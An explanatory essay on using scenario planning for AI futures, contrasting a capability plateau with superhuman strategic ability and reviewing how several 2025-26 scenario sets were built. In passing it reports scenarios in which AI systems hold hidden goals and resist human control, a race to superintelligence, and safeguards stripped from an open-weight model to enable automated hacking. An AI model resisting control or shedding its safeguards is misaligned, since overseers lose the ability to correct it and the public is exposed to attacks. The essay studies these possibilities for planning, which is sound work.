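# Scenario planning for two AI futures: a plateau in capability, or superhuman strategic ability

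## What scenario planning is, and the two AI futures it is applied to here

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe a few different futures, each in enough detail to reason about, and check which of their plans would work in each. Armed forces, oil companies and governments have used versions of the method since the mid-twentieth century. The British government has applied it to artificial intelligence since 2023.

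A scenario is a reasoned description of one way the future could unfold, written to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, which people can later score for accuracy. People easily confuse the two because a vivid scenario reads like a prediction.

The question of how soon AI will overtake people at mental work can be answered with a forecast or a set of scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports a forecast from the latest large survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. That date can eventually be checked against what happens. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, uses scenarios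 to address much the same question. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office attaches no likelihood to any of these. It wants officials to take an existing policy and ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

### Origins at RAND and Shell

The word "scenario" comes from the film business. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND in Southern California, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He spent his free time with screenwriters, and one of them, Leo Rosten, suggested calling the stories "scenarios", as Art Kleiner recounts in *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Kahn laid out alternative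 paths to a nuclear war and so convinced the US Air Force that some sequences of events could end far better than others. He insisted that the paths were hypothetical and saw no need to give them probabilities.

In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, where he applied the technique to society at large. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) valued the detail in scenarios above all. Analysts who stay abstract can skip the awkward dynamics, and they tend to assume without noticing that the future will resemble the present. Writing out a sequence of events exposes the branching points where someone's choice matters. Kahn also addressed the complaint that scenarios can be so unrealistic that they mislead. He replied that nobody can be sure a scenario departs from a reality that does not exist yet, and that an unrealistic scenario counts against that scenario, not against the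 method. This defence is a little too easy, because if only particular scenarios can be bad, it is hard to see what would count against the method.

The business version came from Royal Dutch/Shell. In the 1960s the company planned with a forecasting system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, head of planning at its French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and tried it out on two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that combining the obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice.

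Studying the underlying forces did help, once it became clear that some apparently open questions already had answers. Wack's example is a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, anyone can predict that high water will reach the towns downstream, and roughly on which day. He called such outcomes predetermined elements, and he thought good scenarios had to separate them from real uncertainties.

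Shell began a trial of scenario planning in 1971, led by Wack and his colleague Ted Newland. By 1973 it had recommended the method throughout the group and was phasing out the old system. The planners' 1972 scenarios included a disruption of oil supply in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, and how much Shell gained from the warning is still disputed. A later history of the practice in Harvard Business Review (2013) maintained that predicting the future had never really been its purpose. Other firms and consultancies adapted the method, and the techniques multiplied so much that *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) uses another scholar's phrase, "methodological chaos", to describe the result.

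### Deep uncertainty, and the limits of forecasts about AI

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right. They work because tomorrow mostly resembles today, so they fail at the large shifts, when a company most needs them. In one of his examples, from the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in the following year, but it shrank by 1.8%.

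Standard decision analysis has the planner list the possible futures, give each a probability, and choose the action with the best average result. Formally, the planner picks the action *a* that maximises the sum of *p(s) × u(a, s)* over all futures *s*, where *p(s)* is the probability of a future and *u(a, s)* is the value of taking that action in it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this "predict-then-act" and accept it for many short-term problems. It fails under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Their definition also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Without an agreed *p(s)*, the sum has no agreed answer, and people with a stake in the decision can pick whichever probabilities favour the policy they already wanted.

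Lempert and colleagues instead recommend looking for a robust choice, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, though it may be best in none. A useful measure is regret, the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. In 1973, Shell's planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock they expected did not arrive for another five or fifteen years, and used them to gauge how much the company would regret preparing too early.

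Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, argued in 2024 that AI is a case of deep uncertainty because neither expertise nor forecasting skill yields reliable predictions about it. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but many of the questions that matter have no precedents. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, by one analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, debate existential risks for months, but the two groups' estimates on AI did not converge.

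The Metaculus result is the weakest evidence here. It is old, and other analysts, using a different set of AI questions, rated the platform's performance more highly, though they agreed that AI questions are unusually hard. The disagreement among experts is better supported. Sarma and colleagues found that it persisted in 2026 among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data. The experts' dates are also uncertain. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey just a year before. Respondents gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. Framing the same definition differently can change the answer by ten to fifteen years.

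Forecasts can still be useful. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value. Convergence Analysis argues more narrowly that forecasts alone don't give the people who govern AI "strategic clarity", meaning a good enough view of the situation to evaluate their options and choose between them. It proposes scenario planning as a complement to forecasting and explains why it can't be a replacement. The ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, so planners still have to forecast which scenarios are likelier. Having worked through the scenarios, they know which forecast they need.

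Scenario planning also gives people indicators and triggers to watch. An indicator is a measurable quantity whose value should differ between the scenarios. A trigger is a value of that indicator, fixed in advance, at which people reconsider or change a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest one trigger would be AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that plans that assume a long wait for human-level AI need revising after that point.

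### A plateau, and superhuman strategic ability

A plateau is a period of years in which a particular AI ability stops improving or improves very slowly, so a claim that AI has plateaued needs to name the ability. Sarma and colleagues list several possible causes of a general stagnation, including technical limits, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. They don't develop that scenario, because their analysis assumes that present trends persist at some rate. During a plateau, people would still have the existing AI systems and would spend years working out what to do with them. The Government Office for Science notes that in 2026 AI systems already surpass experts in certain domains, and it sees room for further gains from new ways of building them into products and organisations even if progress slows sharply.

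In the other future, AI has superhuman strategic ability, meaning that it is better than the best groups of humans at making strategic decisions and carrying them out in the real world. Strategic decisions, such as whether to merge with a rival or enter a war, involve high stakes, long-lasting commitments, slow and noisy feedback, and no clear precedent. The idea comes from *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong that attributes the relevant skills to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. To qualify, an AI must outperform whole groups, including staff and advisers, and must have the means to act on its plans.

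Most discussion of advanced AI uses a different milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues define it mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, while noting that other definitions are in use and lead to different forecasts. A system could meet that standard by doing accounting, coding and customer service without changing who makes large decisions. A system could also conceivably surpass humans at strategy without meeting such a broad standard. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises the possibility that some of the abilities in a "better at everything" standard are irrelevant to strategy and harder for AI to reach.

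Strategic ability matters more for planning because it affects who or what makes the consequential choices. The essay, which is about existential risk, argues that humans will be "more like pawns than players" once such agents exist, if the agents neither share human interests nor operate under limits that people can enforce. Even if that is wrong, a board of directors that knows an AI system picks better mergers than its members do has to ask what the board is for. However capable the system is, somebody still has to delegate the decision to it, and not only ask its advice. People may refuse to delegate to a system that would have decided better, or delegate to one that decides worse.

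The essay's author concedes that the concept is as vague as its rivals. A commenter pointed out that the best human groups will be using AI too, so the standard keeps rising and AI might never exceed it, however powerful it gets. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to date the threshold, but less of one for scenario planning, because a scenario only has to be coherent and worth preparing for.

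A plateau and superhuman strategic ability are not the only possible futures, and both could happen. AI could improve steadily for decades and still remain below the best human groups at strategy. It could also reach superhuman strategic ability and then level off, or advance quickly in mathematics and coding while its strategic judgement stalls. The Government Office for Science calls progress so far "jagged". The evaluation group METR found that the software tasks leading models could complete about half the time had grown from roughly 4 minutes' worth of work in March 2024 to 12 hours' worth in February 2026, but the office warns against assuming the same autonomy in other domains. One reason to expect uneven progress is that domains differ in verifiability, meaning how quickly and reliably someone can check the quality of a decision or result. Someone can check a program by running tests,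 but may need ten years to judge an acquisition, and even then cannot know what would have happened without it.

Other people pair AI futures differently. O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* contrasts AI as an "economic singularity" with AI as a normal technology, and looks for strategies that work in either case. Any such choice is somewhat arbitrary. Lempert and colleagues criticize scenario planning in general because a handful of stories will miss important futures, and using only two makes this problem worse. A plateau and superhuman strategic ability are a useful pair because they favor opposite kinds of plans, which makes it easy to spot a plan that suits only one of them. A plan that works in both has a fair chance of working in the futures between them, but it could still fail. For example, an AI adviser might be good enough to win executives' trust but not good enough to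 deserve it, a problem that would arise only in those intermediate futures.

### What a field has to decide in advance

A field is a research community together with the profession that uses its results. In strategic management, for example, business school scholars study why some firms do better than others, and executives and consultants make the decisions the research is about. A field has no chief executive or single plan, but its members still make commitments years ahead based on some assumption about AI, whether or not they state it.

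They have to decide what to study, what to teach, and which decisions to leave to machines. A doctoral student who picks a topic at the end of 2026 may be using that research to look for a job around 2031, a year past the horizon of the British scenarios. Research on making human strategists somewhat better keeps its value if AI's strategic ability plateaus, but could lose much of it if machines outperform the best boards. The delay is even longer for teaching, because a manager trained today may not face a major decision for another fifteen years. Leaving decisions to machines is the hardest of the three choices to reverse, since an organisation that stops making a kind of decision for itself also stops producing people who know how to make it.

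## How AI scenarios are built

Scenario planners reduce a huge number of possible futures to a few that people can use. They usually start from the decision they want to inform. They list the forces that could affect it, rank those forces by impact and uncertainty, and use the top few to distinguish the scenarios. Then they write each scenario as a narrative and check that its parts are consistent. In practice they repeat these steps, because writing a narrative tends to expose contradictions they missed when listing the forces.

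Five sets of AI scenarios from 2025 and 2026 took these steps in quite different ways. The differences matter because nobody using a set will prepare for a future that its builders dropped early.

### From a decision to a short list of uncertainties

The Government Office for Science kept British government intervention out of all its scenarios, because a scenario that already contained a clever British AI policy would be useless for testing policies. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan (US National Security Adviser until 2025) and Tal Feldman, starts from American strategy. Sullivan and Feldman define success as AI that strengthens national security, broad prosperity and democratic values, then ask what would achieve it in different worlds.

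A list of forces easily gets too long. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 "parameters", chosen because a change in any of them could alter a major decision about investment, research or international agreements. It then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped a public backlash against AI as too far "upstream", because a backlash would mostly matter by slowing development or making a treaty more likely, and job losses as too far "downstream", because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

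This filter is useful because crossing two variables that always move together produces futures that can't happen. But a labour ministry might care about job losses more than anything else on the list. By contrast, after reviewers' comments, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a separate uncertainty in 2026 instead of treating it as part of "adoption", because AI could be in wide use without replacing many workers. Both choices are defensible, since the two organisations were writing to inform different decisions.

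The British office ranked factors by importance and uncertainty, and kept only those that were very high in both. It had five in 2023 and now has six: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. A factor that is important but nearly certain belongs in every scenario, so it can't help to tell them apart.

When variables are vague, two people can fill in the same scenario differently. The Centre for Future Generations gave each of its nine parameters a yes-or-no test. For example, "Automated AI R&D" counts as achieved once AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is specific enough for people to dispute.

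### From hundreds of combinations to a few stories

With *n* yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions and keep all eight of the resulting worlds. In 2023 the Government Office for Science had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations had nine, which gave 512, too many to write or read as separate stories.

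Both organisations used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes and removing the contradictory ones. The British team tested each outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations looked at pairs and triplets of outcomes. This saves a lot of work, because rejecting one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512.

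The centre published four such rules:

- It rejected an arms race between the US and China without automated AI R&D, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without runaway progress.
- It rejected a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors combined with an American lead over China of under a year, unless an international agreement coordinates development.
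- Where AI research is not automated, it set aside the case in which alignment (getting AI systems to share their developers' goals) remains unsolved, because the danger would be smaller.
- It left out powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in cases where nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think this unlikely, only less useful to policymakers.

Applying the four rules strictly reduces the 512 combinations to 210. The centre then grouped these into about ten "archetypes" through discussion. So most of the reduction came from people's judgement about which futures were similar and which were worth a policymaker's time, rather than from logic.

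Of the four rules, only the one about conflicting leads removes a real contradiction. The arms race rule is a questionable empirical assumption, because governments can race towards a capability that they wrongly expect to arrive. Sullivan and Feldman keep two worlds in which AI progress is limited and China races for the frontier anyway. Their definition of racing is looser than the centre's, which requires huge state-backed projects aimed at a decisive advantage, so the two sets of scenarios don't directly contradict each other. But a planner who accepted the centre's rule would not prepare for an expensive race over a technology that falls short of expectations.

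As another check, the centre wrote its scenarios as year-by-year narratives, several of which begin the same way and diverge after some event. It then sent the drafts to 20 experts from academia, civil society and government. The first draft of the arms race scenario ended in acute conflict. Reviewers replied that rival states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the centre wrote a second ending.

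### What different designs reveal and hide

The simplest design divides one variable into levels. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), does this with the pace of AI progress. To make each level concrete, it extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

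| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doublings keep their current pace | 24 days | Moore's law |
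| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | DNA sequencing costs |

Small changes in the assumption have large effects. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take *T*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*) months. For software, *T* is about seven months, and the paper's cut-off in October 2025 is roughly 57 months before mid-2030. That allows eight doublings at a constant pace, fewer than five if each takes 30% longer than the last, and about sixteen if each takes 10% less time. In the last case, the total time can never exceed *T*/(1 − *r*), or 70 months, so taken literally the rule makes task length infinite in 2031. This is a good reason to treat the figures as indicative, as Hobbs and colleagues do. The best systems had already passed the "stalls" figure for software by February 2026.

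They also score each scenario on nine OECD capability indicators, from 1 to 5 (roughly human level). The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them. If progress continues, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own reasoning) rise from 2 to 4 by 2030, but social interaction only reaches 3. If progress accelerates, everything except the two physical abilities reaches 5. None of the indicators measures strategic ability, and a 5 means matching humans in general, which is much easier than outperforming the best boards or general staffs. Only a "superintelligence" variant goes clearly beyond a 5.

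That variant is one of eight that Hobbs and colleagues added because using a single variable means assuming that AI's abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. In another, "Socially-Limited AI", systems analyse written descriptions of social situations well but struggle when several people interact. Such a system might draft an excellent merger plan but negotiate it badly. The variants help, but they can't fix another problem with the design, which groups futures by how capable AI is and not by the cause. Progress could stall because the technology hits a limit, investors pull out or governments stop it, and a planner would want to respond differently to each.

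The Government Office for Science also starts with capability, but uses the other uncertainties to distinguish two of its three trajectories. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 out of 5 on capability, and in both, skilled people are still better than AI at strategic thinking, setting goals and negotiating. In Slow Burn, organisations restrict what AI may do and defences against misuse mostly keep up. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match the best proprietary ones, many more countries and companies benefit, and attackers generally outpace defenders. An official who knew only how capable AI would be in 2030 could not tell which of the two to prepare for.

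The British set has no true plateau, although its two slow scenarios are easy to mistake for one. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in both scenarios progress only slows after 2028. The set also has only one scenario for the fastest trajectory, "Take-Off", in which AI systems have hidden goals and resist human control. Because this scenario combines extreme capability with loss of control, readers can't tell which of the two leads to which consequences.

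The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* places five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off), each with two endings, on two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several dominate advanced AI. There are more scenarios than quadrants because the centre also drew on a longer list of parameters. The axes serve more as a map for readers than as a way to generate the scenarios.

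The two endings to Plateau are the most relevant here. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on one last huge training run. In "A bright winter" the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people spend the next two years making good use of cheap, familiar tools. In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds. A rival then releases a comparable open-weight model, a research collective strips out its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments. This second ending depends on a breakthrough, so the label "Plateau" fits it badly, and someone who planned for a plateau from the scenario titles alone would have missed the centre's warning about it.

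Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI progresses towards superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged", whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Their grid of possible answers shows what a policy depends on. People who disagree about export controls, for example, may disagree about the answers to these questions. Where China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as anyone can enforce them if superintelligence is achievable and copying is hard. If AI is bounded and copying is easy, the same controls would do less good and in extreme cases could backfire, because China would replicate the technology while American firms lost foreign customers.

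The grid's weakness is that its answers affect one another. In one world the US pursues superintelligence while China holds back, but Sullivan and Feldman concede that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the US achieved it. That world therefore looks more like a stage on the way to another. Sullivan and Feldman also want officials to choose the most likely world as a base case, hedge against the worst ones, and update the odds as evidence comes in. The OECD paper and the centre, like the British office, decline to give odds.

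### One detailed, dated story

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did not use a grid to write *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", which makes *AI 2027* partly a forecast. They wanted claims concrete enough that people could later judge who had been right.

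In a story like this, each period has to follow from the one before, which raises questions that a grid would leave out. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a model that speeds up its progress on algorithms by 50%, which makes the model much more valuable to a thief. Chinese intelligence officers think they can steal OpenBrain's model perhaps once before security improves, so they have to decide whether to take the current version or wait for a better one. A yes-or-no variable for "model theft" would record whether the theft happened, but not this choice. Kahn likewise praised detail for exposing the points where someone's decision matters.

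The drawback is that the story follows one path, so an early error carries through everything after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated existing trends for 2025 and 2026 and were much less sure of later years, when AI begins to speed up AI research in the story. They thought the jump from an AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than in the story. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Readers can easily miss that distinction in a story with dates, and vivid detail can also make events seem likelier than they are.

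*AI 2027* wasn't written with a particular ending in mind. A second, more hopeful ending was written after the first, from roughly the same premises. According to Inference Magazine's review, the two paths split at a US government oversight committee, after a whistleblower tells the press about the race to superintelligence. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, calls the "race" ending the only realistic one and the "slowdown" ending an exercise in hope. Because the two endings share everything up to late 2027, they cover a narrower range than two separate scenarios would, and neither has AI stop improving before it transforms the world.

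### Building the two-future set

The same steps can produce a set of scenarios for the field of strategic management. The decisions are what the field commits to in research, teaching and delegation over about five years. The driving forces include computing power, training methods, access to companies' private records, the law on directors' duties, and how well strategic decisions can be verified.

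Many of these matter mainly because they affect whether general AI capability keeps rising and whether AI's strategic ability passes that of the best human groups. Both questions are important and very uncertain. Whether executives delegate decisions to AI also matters, but that partly depends on the second question, so it is better used to subdivide the scenarios later, as adoption is in the British set. The answer to the first question is yes only if the leading systems keep improving on most of the OECD's non-physical indicators through 2031. Combining the yes and no answers to the two questions gives four cells.

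| | Strategic ability passes the best human groups | Strategic ability stays below them |
|---|---|---|
| **General capability keeps rising** | Superhuman strategist | Brilliant staff |
| **General capability levels off** | Frozen strategist | Plateau |

In the *superhuman strategist* scenario, AI keeps getting better at nearly everything, including choosing and carrying out mergers, market entries and alliances. With each new system, what people learned the year before about when to trust AI becomes somewhat outdated. Boards that insist on making decisions themselves lose to boards that let AI decide.

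In the plateau scenario, AI systems in 2031 are much like those of a few years earlier, and the best executives still make better strategic decisions than any of them. Companies compete on how well they use tools that everyone has.

A plain choice between "plateau" and "superhuman strategic ability" covers these two cells and hides the others.

In the "brilliant staff" scenario, a supermarket chain in 2031 is considering whether to buy a rival. Its AI systems read every lease overnight and value the business under hundreds of assumptions. The directors still choose better than the systems do, because comparable deals are few and their results are slow to verify. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected rapid progress in mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks, and slower progress where work is open-ended, social and hard to verify, which gives this scenario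 some support. They disagreed about whether better reasoning would extend to long-range planning in complex situations.

In this cell, executives keep their jobs, while scholars who mostly run statistical analyses on company data could lose much of their work. A professor who assumed that strategy research was safe as long as strategists were would be unprepared for this outcome.

The *frozen strategist* scenario needs an explanation of how it could happen. The simplest is that AI surpasses the best human groups before it stops improving. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. Another possibility is that the underlying models stall, but developers learn to build better agents from them and companies give those agents access to their private records. The OECD paper has a similar variant, but the gain is small, with metacognition rising from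 2 to 3. The scenario also may not last, because human groups would keep learning to work with the same systems and might overtake them again.

This cell is worth keeping, even though a strict consistency check might drop it, because it calls for different behaviour. If the machine strategist stays the same for years, people have time to learn where it fails, write rules for it and hand over decisions gradually. This is harder when a new one arrives every few months.

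An example with invented numbers shows how much the plain split can miss. Suppose general capability has a 70% chance of continuing to rise, and strategic ability has a 40% chance of surpassing the best human groups if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Then Superhuman strategist gets 28%, Plateau 27%, Brilliant staff 42% and Frozen strategist 3%. The two headline futures together cover only 55% of the probability, and the most likely cell, Brilliant staff, is one that the plain split hides. Brilliant staff becomes negligible only if general capability is very likely to level off, or if strategic ability almost always surpasses the best human groups when general capability keeps rising.

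### The case for and against using only two

The best argument for having only two scenarios is that people will use them. Sullivan and Feldman think binary outcomes make planning easier, though they concede that reality is more complicated. But they also want a plan ready for each of their eight worlds. The US National Security Council could perhaps prepare that many plans, but a business school's strategy department could not. Thousands of professors, students and executives make a field's choices separately, and they can remember two futures without looking them up.

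One objection to pairing scenarios is that readers turn any pair into a good future and a bad one. *AI 2027* encourages this because its second ending is meant to be more hopeful. In the strategic management set, someone worried about AI may see Plateau as the happy ending, while someone who has invested in AI may see it as a disaster. Either way, they will argue about which future they want instead of preparing for both. The Centre for Future Generations partly addresses this by giving each scenario a better and a worse ending. Its Plateau can bring cheap, trusted tools or a wave of cyberattacks. A superhuman strategist could find better ways to run a hospital system, or make its owners impossible to compete with.

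Readers may also assume, reasonably, that the truth lies halfway between the two scenarios. When the OECD team asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios that the OECD had written out, though all of the experts thought a wide range was plausible. But with only two scenarios, nobody has described the middle. A business school might cut half of its strategy teaching, which would be too much if AI capability plateaus and too little if AI becomes a superhuman strategist.

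The hidden cells mix features of the two headline futures rather than falling midway between them. In "Brilliant staff", general capability rises as high as in "Superhuman strategist", but strategic judgement stays at the level in "Plateau". Someone who averaged the two headline futures would miss this scenario, because they would picture AI that is moderately good at everything.

It seems reasonable to make plans for two futures and test them against four. A dean could draft one curriculum for Plateau and another for Superhuman strategist, then ask how well each would serve a graduate whose AI systems can do all the analysis but can't be trusted to decide which merger to pursue.

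## A plateau: what could stop progress, and what the evidence says

People who say that AI has plateaued, or soon will, can mean four different things. All of AI's abilities might stop improving together. One ability might stall while the others keep improving. AI might keep improving while its use and its effect on the economy barely change. Or companies and governments might hold it back on purpose. Each would have different causes and observable signs, so evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

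### Four kinds of plateau

A *general stall*, the kind in the OECD's stalling scenario, would happen if something that every ability depends on ran short, such as chips, electricity, money, training data or new ideas. New models would then score about the same as old ones on nearly every test, including hard tests that leave plenty of room to improve. The hard tests matter because scores also flatten once models have solved almost all of a test, even if the models are still improving.

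A *stall in one ability* can happen while chips and money are plentiful, because of the way labs train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a vast collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Each task needs an "environment" that can score the result. Anthropic has thousands of these, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Engineers can write environments for programming, but not for mergers, whose results take much longer to verify. Developers could use simulated markets instead, but a model would then learn to win in the simulation, which is only as good as its designers' understanding of real markets. If strategic ability stalls this way, AI will improve faster at mathematics and coding than at advising on large, one-off decisions.

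With *slow uptake*, AI improves but little else changes. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a project instantly, and people still do the remaining 20% at their old speed. The project gets done five times faster, but improving the AI at its own share adds nothing. Test scores can also overstate how useful a system is. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, mentions a benchmark on which the best coding agents pass nearly two-thirds of the individual checks but fully complete only 8 of 101 tasks, which is the figure that would matter to a customer who needs finished work. Under slow uptake, test scores would keep rising while output per worker and spending on AI hardly moved. This isn't itself a plateau in ability, but it could lead to one, because AI companies are counting on their customers to pay for the next generation of chips.

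In a *chosen plateau*, companies or governments agree to limit what they build. Chips would still be on sale and researchers would have ideas to try. Outsiders would see published limits, inspections and perhaps large data centres running old models. They could also be misled, because a company might stop releasing better models but keep building them.

### Chips, electricity, money and data

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the slower rate continued, the capacity sold each quarter in 2031 would still be almost 100 times what it is now. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a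 lull between two generations of chips.

The largest data centres are growing faster than the market as a whole. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a little over threefold a year. Companies can therefore still build much bigger training clusters, even though total sales are growing more slowly than in 2023.

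Electricity could become the limit. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, so a company could own chips it can't power. Memory chips are also scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). So far, the shortage has mostly hurt people buying phones and computers.

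A shortage of money is the most likely cause of a sudden stop, because lenders can change their minds much faster than anyone can build a power plant. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to pay for data centres partly from savings, loans or new shares. In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Investors were already nervous, and an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second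 Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

Falling share prices are poor evidence that the technology has stalled. An AI company can earn less than investors hoped even while its models are improving quickly. Falling prices matter because they make the next round of data centres harder to finance.

AI would keep improving even if spending on hardware stopped growing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study largely from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of growth in "effective compute". Computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. If spending stayed flat, the other two would still produce growth of 4.5-fold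 a year. The true figure would probably be lower, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on new chips, but it would still be well above zero growth.

The evidence on data is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described reports that pretraining was giving disappointing returns. Most people blamed a shortage of good text, but the public evidence fitted equally well with the possibility that more text of the same quality no longer helped much. New sources of data would solve only the first problem. Genewein and colleagues think labs may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world.

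### Diminishing returns, worked through

Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as the amount of computation used to train it grew. The error was roughly proportional to that amount raised to the power −0.05. The exponent is out of date because models and training methods have changed a great deal, but it still shows how steep diminishing returns can be.

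No model can predict text perfectly, so some error will always remain. Call the error above that minimum the reducible error *E*, and suppose that *E* is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used in training. To halve *E*, a lab has to multiply *C* by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. If *C* grows *g*-fold a year, that takes ln(2^20)/ln(*g*) years.

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to halve the error |
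|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 15 |
| Computing power of the largest training runs, past decade | 4-fold | 10 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.5-fold | 9 |
| AI chip capacity sold, 2023 | 6-fold | 8 |
| AI chip capacity sold since 2024, plus better algorithms | 7.5-fold | 7 |
| Effective compute, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it | 10-fold | 6 |

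The rows on chip sales assume that the largest training runs grow in step with sales, which they might not. On that assumption, the slowdown in sales since 2023 lengthens the wait from 8 years to 15, but better algorithms more than make up for it. Algorithms may matter even more than these rows suggest. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. If that is right, people who inferred Anthropic's progress from the size of its computers were looking at the wrong input.

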